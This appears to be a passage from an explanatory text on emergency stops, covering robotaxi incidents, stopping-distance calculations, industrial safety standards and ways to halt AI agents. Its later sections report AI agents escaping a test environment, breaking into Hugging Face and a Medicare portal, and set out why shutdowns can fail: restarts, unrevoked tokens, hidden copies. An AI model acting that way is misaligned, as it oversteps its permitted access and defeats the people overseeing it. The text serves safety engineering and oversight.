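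About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Cruise had programmed its cars to stay where they were after some collisions and to pull over out of traffic after others. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate, traced the wrong response to two errors. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that helped to locate the collision detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software classified it as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The second error was in the car's map, which had the edge of the outermost lane in the wrong place. The car was already in that lane and need not have moved.

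Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the accident. The system carried out the stop its designers had specified, but in response to a collision that had not happened. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

The dragging could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). It ended sooner because the woman's body resisted the car's movement and one wheel turned differently from the others. The car treated this as a vehicle fault and entered a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact. Exponent calls the result an "immediate stop", but the car took another three seconds to halt.

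The car was already pulling over when remote staff connected to it, within five seconds of the collision. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that after a collision a car must not move until it knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly.

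Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 vehicle systems and describes a software update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by then, so if the true rate were once every 100 million miles, the chance of such an accident would have been only about 5 per cent. One accident isn't enough to establish the rate, but it makes the lowest rate in the range less plausible.

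### When a whole fleet stops

Stopping in place has its own dangers, particularly when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, some with passengers on board (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

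Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But a car would sometimes ask remote staff to confirm its decision first, and the power cut led to so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

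A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose a remote team can answer ten requests a minute from cars, and twelve arrive. The backlog grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the last one will wait 12 minutes. The cars may also block each other. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis did this. Answering requests in order may then not clear the street, and staff might have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

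The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This is a common-cause failure, because the same event can create the need for remote help and cut off that help. Axios warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could become an obstacle in an earthquake, flood or fire.

Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. It also planned a software update to make the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should reduce the number of requests, but it relies more on each car's own decisions. Those decisions can be wrong, as when the Cruise car moved off after a collision, although crossing a dark junction is a much more ordinary task.

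### Choosing among imperfect safe states

A robotaxi has no end condition that is safe everywhere. Stopping in the lane is reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway, where another vehicle may crash into the stopped car. Pulling over suits the motorway better but requires the car to drive a little farther, perhaps with faulty equipment or a person underneath. A designer has to compare what must still work for each option, how long it lasts and whom it puts at risk.

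The comparison must include the chance that the machine is wrong about its situation. Suppose a designer judges that dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. After a collision, the car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about one in 10,000. Cruise's car had just hit something it treated as a possible person, and had lost track of it. There was no basis for putting the chance of a trapped person that low, so the car should have stayed where it was. A car that has only lost one of several cameras on a motorway should pull over, because the chance of a trapped person is negligible and the danger of standing in the lane is high.

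Designers can sometimes improve a poor option by changing the surroundings. A fence around a humanoid makes a fall less dangerous, just as clearing people from Alauda's display area made a crash there acceptable.

Designers have to make these choices before an emergency, partly because there is so little time during one and partly because under ISO 13850 they don't belong to the person who presses the button. The equipment needed to make a choice may also have failed by then, so the Munich team's car always has an emergency path already planned. A fixed response can also be tested. Sun and colleagues could try their robot's stop from thousands of starting positions only because they had already decided what the robot would do.

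A response chosen in advance can still be a bad one. Cruise had also chosen its responses beforehand, but the car had to select between them by working out where it had been hit, when its sensors were least able to detect this. A safer rule would have kept the car still after any collision with a possible pedestrian until someone had checked.

Such a rule needs a plan for when nobody answers. A car that has hit someone should stay where it is however long the wait, because moving could make the injuries much worse. A car waiting at a dark traffic light could have a time limit, after which it parks in the nearest safe place without permission. The designer must also consider how many cars might reach that limit at the same time and whether the streets have room for them to park.

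## Adding up the time and distance a stop needs

A safe state protects people only if the machine reaches it before anyone is hurt. To find out whether it can, a designer has to add up every delay between the first sign of danger and standstill:

total time = noticing + deciding + signalling + logic + actuation + braking

The last four terms make up the response time. In a protective stop, a sensor's detection time replaces the first two.

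### Stopping distance

A moving machine covers ground during each of these delays. At speed v, it travels a distance of vt in the t seconds before the brakes take hold. It then slows to a halt at a rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels another v²/(2a). The stopping distance d is the sum of the two:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. A remote supervisor takes 2.7 seconds, about the average for drivers taking over from an automated car, to notice a danger and press a stop button. The radio link and the car's electronics add 0.1 seconds. An automatic system in the same car would start braking after 0.2 seconds. These inputs are assumptions. The last row of the table uses the ten seconds that earlier reviews considered adequate for a fully distracted driver.

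| What starts the stop | Delay | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 0.2 s | 3 m | 16 m | 19 m |
| Supervisor, average reaction | 2.8 s | 39 m | 16 m | 55 m |
| Supervisor, distracted | 10 s | 139 m | 16 m | 155 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the automatic system stops the car with 11 metres to spare. With the average supervisor, the car hits the pedestrian at the full 50 km/h, because it would not start braking until it had gone 39 metres.

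Better brakes would help the supervised car very little. Raising the deceleration from 6 to 8 metres per second squared shortens the stop by 4 metres, about as much as reacting 0.3 seconds sooner. At any speed below about 120 km/h, the car's 2.8-second delay means it travels farther before it starts braking than while it brakes.

### How far away to put a light curtain

In a factory, the machine often stays in one place and the person moves towards it. ISO 13855 sets out how far from the danger a designer must place a light curtain, a pressure-sensitive mat or a similar device. Many engineers know its formula in this form:

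S = K·T + C

S is the minimum distance between the light curtain and the danger. K is the speed at which a person approaches, which is 1,600 millimetres per second for someone walking and 2,000 for a reaching hand or arm. T is the time from when the person breaks the beams until the danger has ended. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it. Ding and colleagues give C as 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30, C is 128 millimetres.

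ISO published a new edition in November 2024. The control equipment maker Pilz gives the new formula in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

DDS replaces C and, according to Controls, Drives & Automation, accounts for people reaching over, through or under the beams. Z adds distance for factors such as measurement errors and brakes that lose force. The two values of K are unchanged, so for a walking person the curtain must still be 160 millimetres further back for every extra 100 milliseconds of stopping time.

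The new edition also covers machines that move towards a person while stopping. Pilz describes an extra term for the distance the machine travels in that time, which accounts for any speed it gains before the stop takes effect. A designer who applied only the older formula to a mobile robot could put the curtain too close.

ISO defines the response time of a protective device as a maximum. A designer can calculate T for the whole system from the times of its parts or measure it. For measurements, Pilz recommends using the highest of ten. If stopping times vary at random, the next stop has a one in eleven chance of taking longer than all ten. This matters little for a machine whose brakes perform almost identically each time, especially as designers also add tolerances, but it matters much more for a system that is usually quick and occasionally very slow.

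The ISO formula does not cover people who are running, jumping or falling, or children under 14. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cross the gap in 40 per cent of the time the designer allowed. If the calculated distance does not fit the site, the standard requires the designer to change the safeguard or the machine.

### The timing of the humanoid's stop

Ding and colleagues broke the stopping time of their humanoid into six stages and recorded where each figure came from. The table gives two totals of the longest times, one using the longest wireless delay they measured and the other using the watchdog limit.

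| Stage | Source of the figure | With measured wireless delay | With watchdog limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | Data sheet | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | Configured | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | Measured | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | Measured or configured | 39 ms | 192 ms |
| Robot's computer processes it | Measured | 20 ms | 20 ms |
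| Robot comes to a balanced halt | Measured on video | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms |
| **Total** | | **1.12 s** | **1.27 s** |
| **K × T at 1,600 mm/s** | | **1.79 m** | **2.04 m** |

Ding and colleagues state a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which is consistent with using the measured wireless delay. However, they identify the watchdog limit as the upper bound for that stage. Using that limit instead adds about 0.15 seconds and moves the light curtain back by 24 centimetres, before any allowance for C.

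The 39-millisecond figure was measured on messages that had already arrived, and the next one could take 150 milliseconds. The watchdog would not trigger at that delay, so the robot would keep moving while a person who had broken the beams walked another 18 centimetres towards it. The 192-millisecond limit applies to every message, including those that never arrive, because the robot enforces it.

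Makers of industrial safety controllers calculate response times from worst-case limits. Phoenix Contact's *Safety Function Response Time (SFRT)* adds the longest watchdog times on the input and output sides, so the sum holds even if a message is late. ABB's *Safety function response time* adds the worst-case delay of every part, plus extra time in case one of them fails. One of its examples totals 58.5 milliseconds, including 10 for a failure. That total covers only the electronics, so the designer still has to add the time the machine takes to stop moving.

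Even 1.27 seconds is not a true bound for the humanoid, because the largest term, the one-second halt, is also a measurement. When the researchers cut the robot's communications, the slowest of their twelve trials took 1.3 seconds. Such a stop doesn't involve the light curtain or safety controller, so it should have taken at most about 1.2 seconds, the watchdog limit plus the halt. The slowest trial exceeded this budget by about a tenth of a second, although Ding and colleagues say that the trials match it. The difference may come from when they started the clock. If it doesn't, the halt can take longer than the second they allowed.

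The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. If it walks at 0.5 metres per second and slows evenly during the final second, it covers another 0.39 metres, for a total of 2.43 metres. Ding and colleagues use a more cautious formula that counts the braking period twice and would add 0.89 metres instead. Either total would take up much of the cell, which measures only 3 by 1.5 metres.

These distances apply when a light curtain detects the person. If a colleague had to notice the person and press the emergency stop button, an average reaction time of 2.7 seconds would add 4.3 metres.

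### Why AI software has no dependable maximum time

AI software often has to detect the danger or carry out the stop, so its running time also belongs in the sum. Engineers would like to use its worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take to run on given hardware. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, explain why this time is hard to establish for a driverless car.

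The car's computer has more work to do at a crowded junction than on an empty road, because there are more objects and laser measurements to process. The processing time also depends on which other programs are competing for memory and graphics processors, and on which data the processor already has in its cache. An upper limit that covered every combination of these conditions would be too high to be useful. Engineers can instead add a safety margin to the longest time they have measured, but Yano and Azumi warn that this can underestimate the worst case.

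*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) shows how much other work on a computer can slow a model down. An image-recognition model running on a small computer's main processor took 14.5 milliseconds on average. With other work running on the computer, the average rose to 104 milliseconds, and one run in a hundred took longer than about 165 milliseconds. A device that runs the model ten times a second would have a run that slow about every ten seconds. The model's answers did not change, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the slowdown.

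Under the same load, 99 per cent of runs on the same board's graphics processor finished within 10.9 milliseconds. Swami also used different software and lower numerical precision for the graphics processor runs, so the processor may not explain the whole difference.

Giving an important program its own processor core doesn't fully protect it, because the cores still share memory. *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* (2026) reports that a drone's flight-control task took about 13 times as long when other programs used memory heavily, even though it had a core to itself. It still took only 51 microseconds, which is negligible for a stop, but the same 13-fold slowdown would matter for a program that normally takes 50 milliseconds. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026) describes an experiment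 in which competition for memory made a test program miss its 30-millisecond deadline about half the time. Pausing the competing program when necessary restored the timing.

Engineers can also remove some causes of delay. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) kept the whole path from camera to display on the graphics processor, so the main processor no longer had to start each step. The variation in total delay fell from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds. This makes an unexpectedly long delay less likely, but the figures are measurements and don't guarantee a maximum delay.

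Some figures that sound like guarantees also come from a limited number of test runs. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) determined a "maximum guaranteed" running time by making a model run faster and faster until it missed a deadline. They then accepted the fastest rate that had no missed deadlines in three batches of 1,000 runs. After 3,000 successes, the true rate of missed deadlines could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At ten runs a second, that would be about one every 100 seconds.

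Delays can also build up between programs that all finish on time. In one version of Autoware, an open-source driving system that Yano and Azumi describe, a timer starts part of the object detection every 100 milliseconds and another starts the control program every 30. If a pedestrian appears just after a detection cycle has begun, the car may wait almost 100 milliseconds to start looking for them, and the result may then wait another 30 before the control program uses it. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.8 metres during these waits alone.

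Yano and Azumi conclude that rare missed deadlines can't be ruled out, so the car needs a fail-safe response to them. A watchdog can be used here too, so that simpler back-up software stops the car if the AI software exceeds its time limit. The sum then includes the time limit and the back-up's response time, which are both easier to bound. If the limit is 300 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres before the back-up takes over.

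Such a timer catches late answers but not wrong ones, so the car will keep going if the software wrongly reports an empty road on time. Language models need a timer even more, because their turns have no time limit.

### Comparing the stop with the time to harm

A stop is in time only if its longest total time is shorter than the shortest time from the first detectable danger to harm.

Car engineers already use a limit of this kind. Under the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, the fault tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, and the safety system must detect the fault and react within that time. Texas Instruments likens it to the "process safety time" in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. The interval is hard to determine. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains that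 engineers can record exactly when a fault begins but rely on subjective judgement for when the hazard would begin. Many dangers, such as a child running into the road, also arise without any fault.

For a vehicle, it is better to compare distances than times. The automatically stopped car in the earlier example takes about 2.5 seconds and 19 metres to stop, so it would stop just short of a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. Comparing times would wrongly suggest a collision, because a car travelling at a steady 50 km/h would reach the pedestrian in about 1.4 seconds.

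On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old crossing the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had come out from behind a tall SUV. In *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before impact. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026) reports that she walked away almost unhurt.

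If the car took 0.2 seconds to react and braked at 6 metres per second squared, it travelled about 5.7 metres between detecting the child and hitting her, and needed about 6.3 metres to stop. On those assumptions, a car going about 1 mph slower would have stopped just in time. A remote supervisor with a 2.8-second delay would have made no difference, because the car would have reached her at full speed in about 0.75 seconds. CleanTechnica reports that Waymo's own model estimates a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

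When a stop would come too late, the designer can lower the speed, increase the distance, make the stop automatic or not deploy the machine. Lowering the speed is effective for vehicles because halving it cuts the braking distance to a quarter, but it helps less when the delay is long. To stop within 19 metres, the supervised car would have to be travelling at about 21 km/h instead of 50. In Santa Monica, there were reasons to slow down before the child was visible. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA noted that it was school drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

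Slowing the humanoid would shorten the distance it travels, but a person walking towards it would still cover 2 metres while it stopped. More distance or a fence would work better in that case. Distance is also the easiest remedy to check, provided that people can't get round it.

An automatic protective stop removes the slowest steps from the total, but it works only if the sensors can recognise the danger. The emergency stop is still useful for slower or unforeseen dangers, as long as nobody relies on it for fast ones.

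If none of these changes makes the stop fast enough, the machine should not operate around people. A driverless car that depends on a remote supervisor to avoid pedestrians should not drive at 50 km/h on a street where someone can step out 30 metres ahead of it.

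## Halting AI agents that act only through software

An AI agent that pays bills or edits files has no momentum, so it has no braking distance. What matters instead is how many harmful actions it completes. If an agent takes r actions a second, and t seconds pass between the first harmful action and the stop, the total is roughly

n = rt + q

where q is the number of actions that still go through after the stop, because the agent has already scheduled them or other systems have already accepted them. A faster stop reduces rt but does nothing about q.

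Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. Its program runs on a rented cloud server and gets its decisions from a language model in the developer's data centre. It has the passwords for the company's bank account and email. It has also started two sub-agents (agents that each handle part of the work) and scheduled a batch of payments for midnight. A manager notices that it is paying fake invoices and wants to stop it.

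### Five ways to stop an agent

| Stop | Who controls it | Typical speed | What may continue | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the model's computation | Model developer or its cloud host | Seconds | The agent's program, the midnight batch, requests already sent | Every customer, if the developer withdraws the whole model |
| End the agent's process | Whoever runs the server | Under a second | Sub-agents on other servers, the midnight batch | Any task the agent had half finished |
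| Revoke its credentials | The bank, the email provider and every other service it can log in to | Seconds to an hour or more | The agent itself, and any access nobody knows about | People and programs that share the credentials |
| Cut its network connection | The company's network staff or the cloud provider | Seconds | Computation on the server, requests already sent | Everything on the same connection, possibly including monitoring |
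| Switch off the hardware | Data centre operator | Seconds at the machine | Copies elsewhere, requests already sent | Every other program on the machine |

These speeds are typical of ordinary computer systems and are not latency bounds. They also leave out the time it takes to reach the person in control.

Ending the agent's process is the closest equivalent to pressing a lathe's emergency stop button, but many servers run a supervisor program that restarts anything that crashes. The agent may be running again seconds later unless someone also disables the supervisor. ISO 13850 forbids such automatic restarts on machines, where only a person may reset an emergency stop.

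Revoking credentials also stops sub-agents and copies that use them. However, an agent often receives a temporary pass, called a token, when it logs in. Some services accept a token until it expires, commonly after about an hour, without checking whether anyone has cancelled it. The agent may also have accounts that no human knows about. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) includes this weakness in its list of six increasingly drastic responses.

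Cutting an agent's network connection lets it keep computing but prevents it from reaching outside systems, such as a bank's. This preserves evidence that switching off the server might destroy. The cut works only if it covers every route out of the server, and queued messages may go out as soon as someone restores the connection.

Switching off the hardware may not stop an AI agent, because cloud software often restarts interrupted work on another machine. It does this because customers pay for services that survive hardware failures. Cutting the mains supply may not even stop the original machine. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

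### Who owns each switch

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), groups the ways to halt an agent into "intervention levels", from the hardware and physical infrastructure to the software and communications the agent uses to act. It explains that each level has one or more owners who are technically able to carry out a shutdown and who may not be the model's developer.

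The owner can usually choose between a narrow action and a broad one. At the network level, the owner might block one internet address or cut the connections between many. At the infrastructure level, the owner might disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broad actions are more likely to stop everything the agent is doing, but they also disrupt more people.

The right way to stop an agent depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its developer may be able to stop them by restricting their access. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broad actions by different owners. The shutdown itself might take seconds, but *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI's case for such controls, warns that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system could need hours, days or longer to reach the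 right people and persuade them to act.

Feldgoise and colleagues list what someone has to establish before ordering a shutdown: where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. These questions are sensible, but there are too many to work through during an emergency.

The company with the payment agent could set up much of this in advance. One button could freeze outgoing payments, revoke the agent's credentials, end all its processes and cancel the midnight batch. The manager would then need to contact other owners only if the agent had spread beyond the company's systems. The button must use credentials that the agent doesn't hold.

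### Actions the agent has already started

Suppose the stop takes effect while the agent is moving $5,000 between two accounts, after the money has left the first but before it has reached the second. If both accounts are in one database, the database treats the two changes as a single transaction. If it can't complete the second change, it reverses the first (a rollback), so no money disappears.

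A rollback can't undo a task that involves several companies. An agent stopped between booking a flight and booking a hotel, for example, leaves the customer with a flight and nowhere to stay. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for such long tasks, which they called sagas. The designer divides the task into steps and gives each one a compensating step that undoes its effect, such as cancelling the flight. A stopped agent can't carry out the compensating steps, and nobody should rely on a faulty one to do it. A person or a separate program has to carry them out instead, using a log that the agent can't alter.

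If the agent sent a payment request and stopped before the bank replied, even a good log won't show whether the bank paid. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice. Many payment services therefore let the sender attach a unique key to each request, and they don't make a second payment if the key is repeated.

Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read or deleting a file that had no backup. In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, points out that shutting down an agent after a cyberattack does not remove the access it has already gained to the victim's network.

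Designers can delay such actions so that a stop can still cancel them. Suppose the payment agent makes 30 payments an hour, the manager takes 20 minutes to notice the fraud, and stopping the agent takes another minute. By then the agent will have made about ten payments. If the bank holds every payment for 30 minutes, all ten will still be waiting and the manager can cancel them. The hold has to last longer than noticing, deciding and stopping combined. The stop must also cancel the held payments, or they will go out after the agent has stopped.

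A held payment goes ahead if nobody objects. Requiring a person's approval is safer for irreversible actions, because nothing happens if the person is slow or absent. But if each of the 30 hourly payments takes a minute to check properly, approvals will take up half of someone's working time, and automation bias will probably make the checks careless. The company might therefore require approval only for large payments and payments to new suppliers, and hold the rest.

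### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial firms had to deal with runaway software long before AI agents. Knight Capital was an American broker whose companies handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent large numbers of unwanted orders to the market, and the firm took about 45 minutes to stop them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and issued *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

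The fault was in a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had updated the program in the preceding days, but a technician missed one of its eight servers, which still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function. When new orders activated the function in 2012, it kept trading without a limit.

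The program produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, averaging nearly 1,500 trades a second. The trades covered over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and its figures were late and inaccurate because of the volume of trading.

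Staff then tried to repair the program while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the program if it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without that guidance, the staff kept looking for the cause, as engineers normally would, while Knight lost $10 million a minute. Some strategies in one trading group shut down automatically when losses passed a limit, but the program that failed had no such shutdown.

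When the orders stopped, Knight also still had positions it had never meant to take. It had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in another 74. The loss came from these positions. If the loss had grown at a steady rate, disconnecting the program after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million, but Knight would still have had to deal with the trades already made.

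### Kill functions in trading rules

EU rules now require the kind of stop that Knight lacked. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must have "kill functionality", meaning that it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel only some of them.

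A companion regulation requires trading venues to have a kill function too. A firm that is technically unable to cancel its own orders can ask the venue to use it, which gives the firm a second stop that doesn't depend on its own software. Neither stop reverses completed trades, so neither would have removed the positions Knight had already built up.

The EU regulation requires firms to test their business continuity arrangements every year and to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, which in effect requires a safe state. Firms must also run an annual stress test with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. Such a test might have exposed the delays in Knight's monitoring screen. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, but Knight's program made about 7,400 trades every five seconds on average. Cancellation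 must be immediate, though the regulation does not define "immediate" in seconds.

The main US rule, Rule 15c3-5, relies more on automatic prevention. The SEC adopted it in 2010, so it already applied to Knight. It requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. These checks are protective stops. The rule doesn't specifically require a kill switch, but the SEC held that Knight violated its general duty to manage risk by having no guidance on disconnecting a faulty system. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, proposed mandatory kill switches in 2015 but withdrew the plan in 2020 in favour of general principles.

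Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. In its initial assessment, Knight mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied, because of a drafting error that nobody noticed. A realistic shutdown exercise would have been more useful than either document, because staff would have discovered that they had no procedure to follow.

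### Two OpenAI incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The dates made public show how long each step in stopping the agents took.

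| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity began | Agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Mid-August |
| OpenAI began to halt it | 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Not in the ministers' statements |
| OpenAI told the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister |

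The times for the first incident come mainly from OpenAI's subsequent technical report. The incident lasted 11 days and 17.5 hours, from the agents' arrival on the internet to the first shutdowns. About 98 per cent of that time passed before the incident was noticed. After the alert, OpenAI took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the test runs, during which the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. One agent completed its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdowns began.

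Hugging Face detected the intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which places it within about five days of the first break-in and before OpenAI's alert. The disclosure gives no time for containment, but OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's own servers.

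OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to unexpected activity by agents in the same type of test, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, the agents were on the internet. A machine operator should find the fault before resetting an emergency stop, but OpenAI had found only part of the fault when it resumed the tests.

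Completing the shutdown took much longer than starting it. On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running on that family of research models. But on 29 July, ten days after the first shutdowns, it found and shut down one more version on its own systems.

OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. It plans to define how serious an event must be before staff escalate it, and who may pause or end the activity. Knight Capital's staff lacked such guidance in 2012.

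The Medicare incident took longer to come to light. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the access happened on 18 June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing past tests, and that on 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal. Staff read the email the next day and told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September.

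Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the delay unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. In that report, the ministers don't say when the access ended. OpenAI discovered it about two months later, in a review of old activity, so even an instant stop button would probably have made no difference.

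Holding risky actions for approval would not have solved this problem either, because a hold works only on actions that pass through it, and both agents acted through routes that their operator had not intended to provide.

### Can there be a single switch?

In the September 2026 Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall asked experts why companies don't simply build one. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, said that a local switch is probably trivial, because "you literally unplug a cable", but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. He thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents so far.

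Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, calls an AI kill switch more of an aspiration than a reality. He notes that people would have to decide when to use it, perhaps before they had all the facts. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers the term "ecosystem of actions" for measures that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and thinks they will fail unless companies have decided in advance how to respond. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to the idea of a switch because it reduces many connected technologies to one device.

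Vermeer's and Baker's views conflict less than they seem to. If one company controls every server and account an agent uses, a single button can operate all the necessary cut-offs, and the person pressing it doesn't need to know how many there are. Once the agent has spread to other companies' systems, no single button can operate all the cut-offs. The Hugging Face incident supports both points. Each company could act on its own servers, but even there OpenAI had trouble finding everything that was running, and Vermeer's cable is useful only to someone who knows which one to unplug.

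Vermeer also doubts that companies would use a switch if they had one, because a shutdown costs them money and may help their competitors. Better engineering won't remove that incentive. Toyota has a similar incentive to keep its assembly lines running, and deals with it by treating stops as part of normal work. But stopping an AI service may affect thousands of customers who never agreed to interruptions.

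### A signal that keeps chips running

Hall reports that Nitzberg suggests building the stop into the chips in data centres. Each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. A wireless emergency stop has a similar watchdog, but its messages come from a handheld remote rather than a government.

Proposals for hardware kill switches vary. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a proposal for an extra processor that holds a cryptographic licence, which a regulator could revoke and might have to renew periodically. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls that authorities could apply at data centres.

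The advantage is that the stop doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Cutting the chip's network connection would stop the agent instead of freeing it from control. The signal would also work without the operator's consent, provided the operator couldn't tamper with the chip. It would work on any model, including one whose developer had lost control of it.

The main difficulty is choosing the time limit. A service that works 99.99 per cent of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year. If every chip stopped after one minute without a message, a single outage of that length would shut down all of them, including those that hospitals and banks depend on. With a 24-hour limit, the chips would keep running through the outage, but a dangerous agent could also keep running for up to a day after the signal was cut. Even one minute is long for fast software such as Knight's program, which averaged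 about 89,000 trades a minute.

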